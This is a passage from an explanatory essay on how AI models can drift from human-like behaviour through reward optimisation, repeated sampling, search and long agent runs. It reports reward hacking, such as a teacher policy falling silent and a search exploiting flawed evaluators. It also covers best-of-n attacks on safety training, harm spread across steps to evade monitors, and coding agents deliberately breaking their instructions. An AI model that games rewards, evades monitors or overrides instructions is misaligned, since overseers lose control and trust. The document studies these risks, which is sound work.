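Here ξ is the imitator, π is the reward-seeking policy, and K is the length of the shortest program that specifies a given object. U is the measure of success, such as total reward, which takes very little code to specify. E is the new event. The third term is the length of a number that specifies how much reward the policy must get, where v can be any level below the best attainable and ξ(x) is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for the search and does not depend on the event or the length of the run.

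If the instruction fitted into 20 bits, the imitator would have to give it about one millionth of its probability, and following it would cause a divergence of at most 13.9 nats. A real instruction of this kind would surely need more bits. But training often limits the average divergence per token, and a limit of 0.01 nats per token allows 1,000 nats over 100,000 tokens. A policy can also imitate people faithfully until something new happens, then use all the divergence it still has available at once.

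More training data hardly helps. The amount of data affects the bound only through K(E), which rises slowly as simple events stop being new. For example, after a million steps, reaching step 10⁹ is still a new event for the imitator. After a billion steps, so is reaching step 10¹², which takes barely any more code to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

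Other distance measures can be worse. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest change in the probability of any set of outcomes. If developers limited this distance, only the actions that maximise reward would become more likely, even if the policy started from a perfect copy of the person.

The theorem proves that some reward-seeking policies incur only a small penalty. It doesn't prove that training will find one, or that the policy will be harmful. Cohen and colleagues argue for the harm separately, on the grounds that rewards are imperfect. They have in mind an agent that can recognise it could get the maximum reward permanently by taking control of how its reward is set. The claim that damages the typicality argument is that a penalty based on a model of human behaviour gives the least protection in new situations, where there is no human behaviour to learn from.

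### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this reasoning on Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model from Mistral released in 2023. The base model wrote the student's side of a conversation, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. A separate program scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the teacher's reward was the sum of these scores over a 256-token conversation.

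The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. Whenever the teacher found a strategy that scored well, the reward outweighed the penalty, and when they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the teacher learned nothing. They replaced it with a hard limit on the teacher's total divergence from the base model over the conversation. Three training runs had a limit of 20 nats and four had a limit of 10. The researchers discarded one of the four because its teacher had learned much less than those in the other runs.

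With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the scoring program gave empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. Empty turns use very few tokens, so many fit in one conversation. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more. A limit of 10 nats was too low for complete silence, but the teacher used nearly all of it to achieve partial silence.

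Most of the divergence from the base model came at the beginning of the conversation. Once a transcript contains several empty turns, a base model itself predicts more of them, so staying silent adds almost no further divergence. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation without raising the limit on total divergence, the share of empty turns stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20. The longer conversation lowered the divergence per token but did not make the teacher behave more normally.

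GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the less optimised teacher by a wide margin:

| Pair compared | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat teacher | Base model, 85% | Base model, 71% |
| Base model and 20-nat teacher | Base model, 89% | Base model, 96% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat teachers | 10-nat teacher, 82% | 10-nat teacher, 86% |

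Always following a plan that the base model follows with probability one in 22,026 requires a KL divergence of 10 nats from the base model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the model playing the teacher was further from human behaviour than its measured KL divergence suggested.

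The result supports the claim that reinforcement learning can push an imitator into simple, inhuman behaviour with only a small KL divergence from the original model. That behaviour, silence, is far from a dangerous new strategy. It counts as novel because it is very improbable in this setting, but anyone who had studied the scoring program might have predicted it. The experiment also did not test whether the best policies are usually simple, as the theory requires. Cohen and colleagues say that both the base model and their training were too weak to show the full failure, and no one seems to have published a direct replication on a current model.

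*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) later finds the same trade-off with a different reward, which a model earns when its answer agrees with the majority of its own attempts. The penalty adds up over every token that changes, so a model can collect the reward with little penalty by settling on one final answer. This changes a few tokens and leaves pages of reasoning almost untouched. An overseer who read only the reasoning would notice little difference.

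### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose fixing this with a more cautious imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda designed in 2022. It keeps every hypothesis about the person it imitates that still has substantial weight, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those hypotheses assigns. Suppose three hypotheses put the chance that a nurse will phone the doctor at 60%, 50% and 70%, and the chance that she will wait at 40%, 50% and 30%. The imitator phones with probability 50% and waits with probability 30%. In the remaining 20% of cases, it asks a person what to do.

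If one of the surviving hypotheses is true, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. A policy within a given KL budget of this imitator is then also within that budget of the person, so it cannot do anything the person would never do. Cohen and colleagues describe this change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

This approach has considerable drawbacks. Someone has to be available to answer the imitator's queries, although these can't continue at any fixed rate forever, because the cubes of the query probabilities have a finite sum. A policy tied so closely to human behaviour would also lack some of the abilities that make superhuman systems attractive. Most importantly, nobody knows how to build the imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but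 they hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because every model might miss the same possibility.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead makes the reward cautious, by training the reward model to score doubtful responses low. In its experiments, policies trained on this reward did better without a KL penalty than with one, whereas an ordinary reward model needed the penalty to prevent reward hacking. This is easier to build, but it does nothing to keep a model human-like, so the policy can still come to favour a strange plan that the cautious reward model rates highly.

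### Training without the penalty

Much recent training doesn't use a KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from the Chinese company ByteDance and Tsinghua University, leaves it out. The researchers argue that a model learning to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway, so the restriction isn't necessary. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption* (2026) and *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) also omit it, the latter when training a model with 27 billion parameters. Leading companies disclose little about their recipes, so these examples can't establish whether the largest training runs use the penalty.

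Removing the penalty for diverging from the base model can improve performance. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a strong penalty delayed the breakdown of training but left the model much less accurate, because it stayed too close to the base model to explore. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) derives a similar trade-off mathematically. The penalty preserves variety if the base model is already capable, but it can prevent a weak one from learning. Developers therefore have a reason to remove the penalty on problems where typical solutions aren't good enough.

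DAPO limits how far one round of training can move a token's probability, but that limit is relative to the previous round, not the original model. A token with a probability of 1% can rise to about 1.28% in a round, and at that rate it would pass 50% after 16 rounds. The original model still matters because training can only reward what the model produces. Each round in the DAPO experiment sampled 16 answers to each of 512 problems, or 8,192 in all. A strategy that appears in one answer in a million would turn up about once every 122 rounds, and no reward could strengthen it until then.

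## How repeated sampling, selection and search bring out rare outputs

Anyone who wants an unusual answer from a finished model also has to wait until the model produces it. The simplest remedy is to ask many times. If each sample has the same small probability p of being the output in question, and the samples are independent, the chance of getting it at least once in n samples is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

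because (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that every sample misses. For an output with a probability of one in a million:

| Samples | Chance of at least one | Average number |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 1 billion | practically 100% | 1,000 |

With a billion samples, the chance of missing every time is less than 10⁻⁴³⁴. In general, n samples will probably include a given output if its probability is about 1/n or more, but are unlikely to include it if it is much rarer. By Byrnes's guesses, a thousand samples from a pretrained model would probably include a proof of his difficult theorem, whereas a billion from an untrained network would be useless.

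An output that turns up once in a million samples has no effect unless something picks it out or acts on it directly. A scorer can pick it out after all the samples are generated, while a search program can pick out promising attempts along the way and build on them. A widely used model can also deliver it to a user without anyone choosing it.

### Keeping the best of n

In best-of-n the scorer makes the choice. It may be a set of unit tests, a reward model or a person. Selection moves the output distribution away from the model's own by at most

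ln n − (n − 1)/n nats.

This formula follows from how much best-of-n changes the probability of each output. If a share u of the model's samples score lower than a given output, best-of-n selects that output only when the other n − 1 samples all score lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹. The output could be any one of the n samples, so best-of-n multiplies its probability by n × uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs gives the formula.

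In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the formula, which researchers had often quoted as an exact value, is only an upper bound on the divergence. Suppose a model has two equally likely answers and the scorer prefers one of them. The divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples we draw, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when every output is so improbable that n samples rarely include the same one twice.

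The divergence is at most 5.9 nats for a thousand samples, 12.8 for a million and 19.7 for a billion. These limits are small because divergence is logarithmic. Best-of-n can still make an output up to n times as probable, the same cap as for a quantilizer that keeps the top 1/n. With a million samples, it can therefore make a one-in-a-million plan likely. If that plan scores highest and all other outputs tie, the best of a million samples is the plan 63% of the time, at a divergence of 8.1 nats. Over an answer of 1,000 tokens, that averages less than a hundredth of a nat per token. Even for the best of a billion samples, the divergence is within the 20 nats that Cohen and colleagues allowed the teacher who stopped talking.

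### What thousands of attempts can solve

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much models gain from extra attempts in *Large Language Monkeys*. They gave two of Meta's Llama-3 models, tuned to follow instructions, 10,000 independent attempts at each problem in four collections: school word problems, harder mathematics (MATH), formal proofs and competitive programming. For a fifth collection, SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real issues from software projects, they gave a DeepSeek model 250 attempts at each issue. They later added smaller models. Their measure was pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

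| Model and task | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B, competitive programming | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
| All eight Pythia models, competitive programming | 0% | 0% (10,000) |

The 56% on SWE-bench Lite beat the 43% solved by the best single-attempt system of the time. In most cases the share of problems solved rose steadily with each tenfold increase in attempts. Under the formula, the chance of solving a single problem jumps fairly suddenly around n = 1/p. A collection mixes problems whose solutions have a probability of one in ten with others at one in ten thousand, so the jumps come at different points and add up to a gradual climb. The Pythia models' zeros are what we would expect if they produced good programs far less often than once in 10,000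 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models saw too little code in training.

The Pythia result on MATH may overstate the model's ability, because only the final answer counts and 10,000 guesses will get some answers right by luck. The researchers read 105 chains of reasoning that led a Llama model to correct answers on the school problems and found over 90% of them valid, but this check did not cover Pythia.

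People had already solved the problems in these collections. A working repair that DeepSeek's model found only once in 200 attempts may have been routine for a competent programmer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that repeated sampling recovers outputs a model seldom produces, but weak evidence about whether it can find solutions outside human practice.

### Search that builds on its own best attempts

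Search can find much rarer outputs than independent sampling. Suppose a good program needs three improvements, and a model makes each of them once in 1,000 attempts. Independent sampling produces all three together once in a billion attempts. A search program can instead keep any attempt that scores better and give it to the model as the next starting point. After 3,000 attempts, the search has a 58% chance of having found all three improvements, compared with 0.0003% for independent sampling. The cap on best-of-n no longer applies, because the prompt changes at each stage. But the method depends on a score that rises with each separate improvement. If only the finished program scores, the chance of success is again one in a billion per attempt.

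*FunSearch* (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023) describes an early system of this kind at Google DeepMind. A user supplied a simple starting program and an evaluator, code that ran and scored each candidate. The system gave a language model some of the best programs so far, the model wrote new ones, and the system added the best of these to the pool. One task was the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. In some settings the programs produced the largest cap sets anyone had found, the biggest increase in their known size in 20 years.

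FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, rewrites whole files of code. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, report that it needs thousands of samples where FunSearch used millions, and that it benefits from stronger models, which FunSearch did not. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) presents the system's best-known result, a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, which improved on Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm. AlphaEvolve reached it through 15 successive changes to a program that looks for multiplication algorithms.

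Georgiev and colleagues mostly used AlphaEvolve in this indirect way. Each program it wrote had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best mathematical object found so far, and could try millions of candidates in that time. Ordinary code finds the object, and the language model never assigns it a probability. The program may look like any competent programmer's work and still return something nobody expected. Knowing how people write search programs would help an overseer predict the code, but it would hardly help them predict the result.

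AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solution on 23 of 67 problems and matched it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. Georgiev and colleagues judged that it excels at finding constructions that combine standard ideas and are "already within reach of current mathematics", but that nobody had spent the time to find. They judged that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. Human hints mattered a great deal. On one problem, AlphaEvolve found only mediocre constructions until the researchers told it that a better size was possible, but not how to reach it. It then found several constructions of that size.

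Even so, a search can surprise the people who set it up. In October 2025 the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg and his colleagues were looking for pairs of permutations (orderings of a set of cards) that maximised a certain measure of complexity. An overnight AlphaEvolve run returned about 50 lines of code. When the number of cards was a power of two, the program simplified to about five lines, and the mathematicians worked out that it was building enormous higher-dimensional cubes, which they had neither asked for nor expected. One of them, Geordie Williamson, told Quanta Magazine that the structure had been in front of them for 50 years. The evaluator selected the program, but people had to recognise what was interesting about it.

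These are successes that researchers chose to publish. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) instead examined 121 complete runs of four similar systems on 16 tasks, with 100 rounds in each run. The most common edit changed numerical settings. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines that the model added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier. The researchers also took 15 programs from the middle of runs and used ordinary tuning software to adjust each program's numerical settings in 24 trials. In 13 cases, the software matched or beat the run's final score. Structural changes were rarer than changes to settings but more likely than the average edit to improve the score.

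For each of 36 programs that had set a new best score, Pelleriti and colleagues also gave a model the original prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically scored about three quarters as high as the original. Someone who had seen these reruns could have roughly predicted how well the search would do, but would have had trouble predicting the code it would produce.

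Newer systems also change the model during the search. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to a single problem while the model tries to solve it, so that good attempts change the weights as well as the next prompt. With an open model, this method set new records on almost every problem its developers tried. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) quotes the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, on a circuit design that was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next AI chip. Dean gives no details of the circuit, so it is hard to tell whether it differs from what engineers do or only from what they would have guessed.

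### Rare outputs that nobody picks

A chatbot service can produce rare outputs without a scorer or search program, simply by answering many queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed models answer billions of queries a day, while a test set usually contains hundreds or thousands. If one answer in a million is harmful, a billion answers include about 1,000 harmful ones, each sent to the user who asked. If the model is using tools, the software running it may carry out a harmful action before anyone reads the output.

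The volume of output matters more for harm than for discovery, because a harmful output can do damage without anyone recognising it as unusual, as when a command deletes a database. A discovery has to be recognised before anyone can use it. If a model gave a brilliant proof to a student who wanted help with homework, the student might well not realise it was new, and it would be lost when the conversation ended.

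Jones and colleagues tried to forecast such behaviour from small tests. A query that produces a safe answer today may still have some chance of producing a harmful one, which they call its elicitation probability. The highest elicitation probability among 10,000 queries is usually greater than the highest among 100. They found that if p is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, then −ln p falls roughly as a power of n.

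Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 0.0045% chance of producing a harmful answer (its elicitation probability, p), and the worst in 1,000 has a 0.67% chance. Then −ln p has halved, from 10 to 5. If it halves again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of 8%, and the worst in 100,000 will have 29%. So a larger set might contain a query that often produces harmful answers, even though the worst of the first 1,000 would do so less than 1% of the time.

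The main experiment covered instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries. They fitted the trend to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries, then predicted the highest probability in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. To save computing, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, whereas a simpler statistical method was too low 72% of the time. The researchers also tested whether different instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their predicted probabilities were off by 0.05 on average.

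These forecasts assume that future queries resemble the test queries, which will be false if attackers adapt or people start using the model for something new. The experiments also extended the trend by at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones requires six. The method also needs a test for the behaviour, so it can only estimate the frequency of behaviours that someone has already thought of. This limits its use in assessing the typicality argument, which is about novel solutions.

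### Sixty-four agents and a 50-year-old conjecture

In July 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which several mathematicians had posed independently, mostly in the 1970s. OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* shows that if removing any one line from a finite network of points and lines never cuts one part off from another, then some collection of loops passes along every line exactly twice. On a cube, the outlines of the six faces do this, since each edge borders two faces. The hard cases are networks that cannot be drawn flat without lines crossing, because they have no faces to use.

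OpenAI also released the prompt, *Prompt Used for “A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”*, which defines the terms and asks the model to resolve the conjecture completely. The rest of the prompt is largely about effort, as Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports. It tells the model to divide the work among as many as 64 agents running in parallel, not to dismiss the problem because it is unsolved, and to spend at least eight hours before considering giving up. The run took just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*.

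These instructions make sense if the model has learned from people how to respond to famous open problems. People usually write that such a problem is open, and mathematicians have found that models try to avoid these problems by citing past failures. An imitator's typical answer therefore contains no proof. The 64 agents increase the number of attempts, and the encouragement increases the chance that each attempt is serious. In the rare-event formula, a prompt that raises p from one in a million to one in a thousand has about the same effect as taking a thousand times more samples.

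The proof was short and combined methods that people had already tried, with few new ideas. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that a reputation for difficulty may keep people from spending time on a problem, and he expected models to find more easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. If that explains this case, people had missed the proof because too few of them persisted, rather than because it required an alien way of thinking. A single success is also not enough to estimate how often models succeed. Terence Tao had told Quanta Magazine a few months earlier that models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures", and the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October 2026 are a better guide to the success rate.

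### Whether search needs a reliable checker

Producing a good answer among thousands of bad ones is no help if nothing can recognise it. Brown and colleagues found this on the MATH benchmark. As the number of attempts by the smaller Llama model rose from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They then tried to pick out the correct answers by majority vote, with a reward model, or with both together. The best improvement from any of these methods over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. A majority vote discards rare answers by design. The reward model was a small one from 2024, and later ones may do better.

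When correct answers are rare, a checker's rate of false passes has to be about as low as the rate of correct answers. Suppose one answer in a million is correct, and the checker passes every correct answer but also one in a thousand of the wrong ones. A million samples then yield about one correct answer and 1,000 wrong ones that pass, so a passing answer chosen at random will be wrong 99.9% of the time. Proof-checking programs can achieve a low enough rate of false passes, but people judging by impression usually can't.

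When the checker is poor, search finds bad answers that score well. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the evaluator. If an evaluator tests whether a function is positive at selected points only, the search can find a function that dips below zero between them. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored winning programs from programming contests on hidden tests. In two of the four systems, the search had overfitted to the visible tests on at least 30% of the problems. So the lack of a reliable checker limits what search can achieve, but doesn't make its results predictable. An overseer may get a useless answer that looks excellent for a reason nobody considered.

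Some harmful aims also have very good checkers. Trying a password shows whether it opens an account, and running a program that attacks a server shows whether it gets in. To test whether a model had given useful instructions for making a dangerous substance, Jones and colleagues just looked for a keyword in the answer. Beirami and colleagues cite work that uses best-of-n to get past models' safety training, where an attacker keeps trying until the model complies. In such cases the attacker does the selecting and needs no special skill to recognise success.

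Other aims are much harder to check. Nobody can test a million plans to seize control of a country and keep the best one, because the first failure would alert the authorities. The plans could be tested in a simulation, but the search would then favor plans that exploit the simulation's mistakes, and these might fail in practice. Search therefore adds most to the danger where someone can test attempts privately, repeatedly and with little effort. Breaking into software is a good example, since an attacker can often run a copy of the target on their own machine.

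## How long chains of ordinary steps can add up to an unusual plan

A model acting as an agent can also reach an unusual result through a series of steps that a person could easily have taken. It may lean slightly in the same direction at every step. It may make a mistake that leads to a situation its training data don't cover, and then make more mistakes. Or it may combine familiar steps in a new way.

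### Five hundred small choices

Suppose a newspaper has a model edit its coverage of an election for mayor. In 500 places, two wordings are equally accurate, but one is slightly kinder to the current mayor. Human editors choose each wording half the time, while the model chooses the kinder one 60% of the time. For one choice, the model's KL divergence from the editors is

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.109 − 0.089 = 0.02 nats.

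If the choices are independent, the divergences add up to about 10 nats, which was Cohen and colleagues' stricter limit for the teacher over a whole conversation. The model chooses the kinder wording in 300 of the 500 choices on average, and human editors do so in 250. The standard deviation for editors is √(500 × 0.25), or 11.2, so the model's average is about 4.5 standard deviations above theirs. An editor would choose 300 or more kinder wordings about once in 200,000 attempts, whereas the model does so about half the time.

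The gap between the averages grows in proportion to the number of choices, but the spread among editors grows only with its square root:

| Choices | Editors' average | Model's average | Gap in standard deviations | Total divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 12 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 60 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 250 | 300 | 4.5 | 10.1 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 8.9 | 40.3 |

Five hundred choices is not many for an agent. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) analyses 2,518 agent runs. These averaged 28 steps on software repairs and 33 on command-line tasks, and some had as many as 200. One step can involve several choices, and a company may run the same agent thousands of times.

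A low probability alone doesn't make a plan unusual. For the human editors, every particular sequence of 500 choices has a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, whether it is perfectly balanced or favours the mayor every time. We therefore have to compare kinds of plan, such as all the edits with at least 300 kinder wordings, and choose the kind before looking at the result, because any long sequence contains some rare pattern.

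The example also assumes that every editor is neutral. If one editor in 1,000 likes the mayor and leans the same way as the model, 300 kinder wordings will turn up about once in 2,000 attempts, and colleagues will recognise the result as ordinary favouritism. A steady lean produces something novel only if hardly anyone shares it.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Someone who learned to drive by watching an expert has never seen how to get a car out of a ditch, because the expert never drives into one. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that, because of such gaps, an imitator that errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert gets into can average as many as T²ε extra mistakes over T steps.

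The square comes from multiplying the chance of a first mistake by the number of later steps the imitator can then get wrong, both of which grow with T. Suppose the imitator errs once in 1,000 steps. If it recovers immediately, it averages 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps and 0.2 in 200. If it gets every step wrong after its first mistake, it averages about 5 in 100 steps and 19 in 200.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger. The imitator acts, the expert labels each situation the imitator reaches with the right action, and the imitator trains further on those labels. The number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to the number of steps, T, provided the expert could recover from the imitator's errors.

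Language models may be less prone to this problem than the formula suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses imitators trained with the logarithmic loss that pretraining uses. It bounds how far whole runs depart from the expert's, instead of adding up errors step by step. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the imitator is capable of matching the expert exactly, mistakes need not grow faster than T. Human writers vary, though, and the paper proves that for experts who vary, growth with the square of T can be unavoidable unless wrong steps are easy to recover from. In its small test on language generation, the length of the text made little difference. The problem can be worse for robots, whose movements vary continuously. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that their errors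 can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, measured the effect in coding agents. They trained a small instruction-tuned Qwen3 model to copy the runs of a larger model. They let the small model work on 100 tasks by itself and compared its token probabilities with the larger model's in the situations it reached. The divergence per token fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in training, but rose to 0.126 as training continued. With a version of DAgger, the divergence stayed near 0.10, and the model solved 27.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 22.9% from copying alone.

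Language models also continue patterns in their own text, including mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and the knowledge for a long task, so that they only had to carry it out. The models made more mistakes when the context included their earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning before each answer reduced it.

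Departures of this kind mostly make an agent worse at its task. An agent that is lost in a codebase may do things no programmer would do, but it is unlikely to carry out a clever plan that way. Better models also make fewer mistakes. If errors are independent and the agent never recovers from them, an agent that gets 99% of steps right has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance of completing 693. Greater reliability does not remove a consistent bias in the agent's choices, and it lets that bias accumulate over more steps.

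### Telling a steady lean from a muddle

One strange run doesn't show whether the agent tends to err in a particular direction or just made a random mistake. To distinguish the two, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and divided the error into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which changes from run to run. They called the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

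On SWE-bench Verified, the researchers ran each model 30 times on each of 500 tasks and recorded which tests its code passed. If the code fails a test in all 30 runs, the error is all bias. If it fails in 15, the error is 0.5, the sum of a squared bias of 0.5² = 0.25 and a variance of 0.25. Variance is half of the error, so the incoherence is 50%. For a single test, the incoherence equals the share of runs that pass.

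The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models, all from 2025. They also used questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, with at least 30 samples for each. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard tasks take longer, so the researchers also compared runs of the same task to separate length from difficulty. Runs with more actions than the median were more incoherent, although their scores were similar. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but, if anything, less consistent on the hardest.

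In another experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks came closer to the target, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance, so a larger share of their remaining error was scatter. Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

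*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* objects to the comparison of longer and shorter runs because a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the possible answers than a short one can. The extra variety might therefore come from the questions rather than the models. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, by RobertM, objects more broadly that a large share of variance doesn't show that a model has no goals contrary to ours. In the discussion of RobertM's post, the researchers conceded that "coherence" was a confusing word for the consistency of errors between samples, but maintained that the link with length was extremely robust.

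RobertM's objection is stronger when small choices add up. If the target in the newspaper example is the human average, the model's squared bias for one choice is 0.1² = 0.01 and its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the incoherence is 96%. For the total number of kinder wordings, the squared bias is 50² = 2,500 and the variance is 120, so the incoherence is under 5%. Behaviour that looks like noise in a single choice therefore looks purposeful in the total. Hägele and colleagues scored finished code only by whether it passed its tests, so their results wouldn't show a tendency that doesn't make a test fail. They also say that their tasks had no badly specified rewards, and that they would expect bias to dominate if there were any, so their measurements largely exclude reward hacking.

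Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested whether coding agents drift towards some values more than others. They gave the agents 12 tasks in a row and an instruction that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. In some runs, comments in the code argued for the opposite value. They then swapped the two values. If the agents favoured one value, they should break the instruction against it more often, whereas random errors should affect both instructions about equally.

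OpenAI's GPT-5 mini leaned strongly toward security. When it was told to save time by skipping a security check, and comments argued for security, it broke the instruction in all ten runs by the ninth task. A second model read the transcripts and judged these violations to be planned. When the instruction favored security and the comments argued for saving time, GPT-5 mini showed little drift. In another test, agents were told to write passwords into the code but increasingly left them out, even when no comments urged them to. The second model found no plan behind these omissions, so the agents may simply have failed to follow the instruction. The codebases were small and the choices somewhat contrived, but the experiment did distinguish planned violations from apparent failures to follow instructions. The planned violations had a familiar purpose, since many programmers would also object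 to skipping a security check.

Drift can also pass from one model to another. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models manage a simulated share portfolio for 30 quarters with a fixed goal, such as maximising profit, while pressing them through emails and news stories to cut emissions instead. All four models drifted to some degree. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, which barely drifted. But several kept buying the wrong shares when they took over a run in which the older GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 reliably resisted across versions of this test. The newer models may have been treating the record of past trades as a pattern to continue.

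### Familiar steps in a new combination

A model can also produce a new plan without any bias or mistakes. Someone who knows 1,000 techniques can form 10¹⁵ different five-step sequences from them, if repeats are allowed. People can have tried only a tiny fraction of these sequences. Most are useless, but a model may find a useful one that people have missed, as happened with the proof of the cycle double cover conjecture.

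Harmful combinations can be just as hard to recognise from their individual steps. Suppose a user asks an agent for a jeweller's opening hours, then the dates of the owner's holiday, and finally the manual for a particular alarm. Each request is ordinary, but together they suggest a burglary. *TRACE* (2026) describes long agent runs in which the evidence of harm is spread over several steps, appears late or is very sparse, so a monitor has to combine weak signals.

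### What a reviewer would need to see

*AgentDoG2* (2026) distinguishes two ways to review an agent. A step-level reviewer judges the next action before it happens, based on the request and the history. A reviewer of the whole run sees every action and its result, but only after the run is over.

Step-level review can stop a plainly dangerous command, but it is nearly useless against a slight bias if the reviewer judges each choice separately. Suppose the newspaper's chief editor sees one choice and must guess whether the model or a neutral editor made it, with both equally likely. Her best guess is right 55% of the time. If she instead counts the kinder wordings in all 500 places and guesses that the model made the choices when there are 275 or more, she is right about 99% of the time. She can do this only if she knows how often people choose each wording and thinks to check for favouritism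 towards the mayor.

Checking for many kinds of lean causes false alarms. With 100 independent checks, a neutral editor would fail at least one about three-quarters of the time. Raising the limit to 300 would nearly eliminate false alarms, but the biased model would then go undetected about half the time. The chief editor would also have to check separate jobs together, because the same lean can be spread across 50 articles with ten choices each instead of appearing in one long series.

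A low error rate per step can also be misleading. If one step in 1,000 is unsafe, about 3% of 33-step runs and 18% of 200-step runs contain an unsafe step. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends reporting where violations occur and how many runs contain any, because an agent can look safe on average and still occasionally produce a catastrophic chain.

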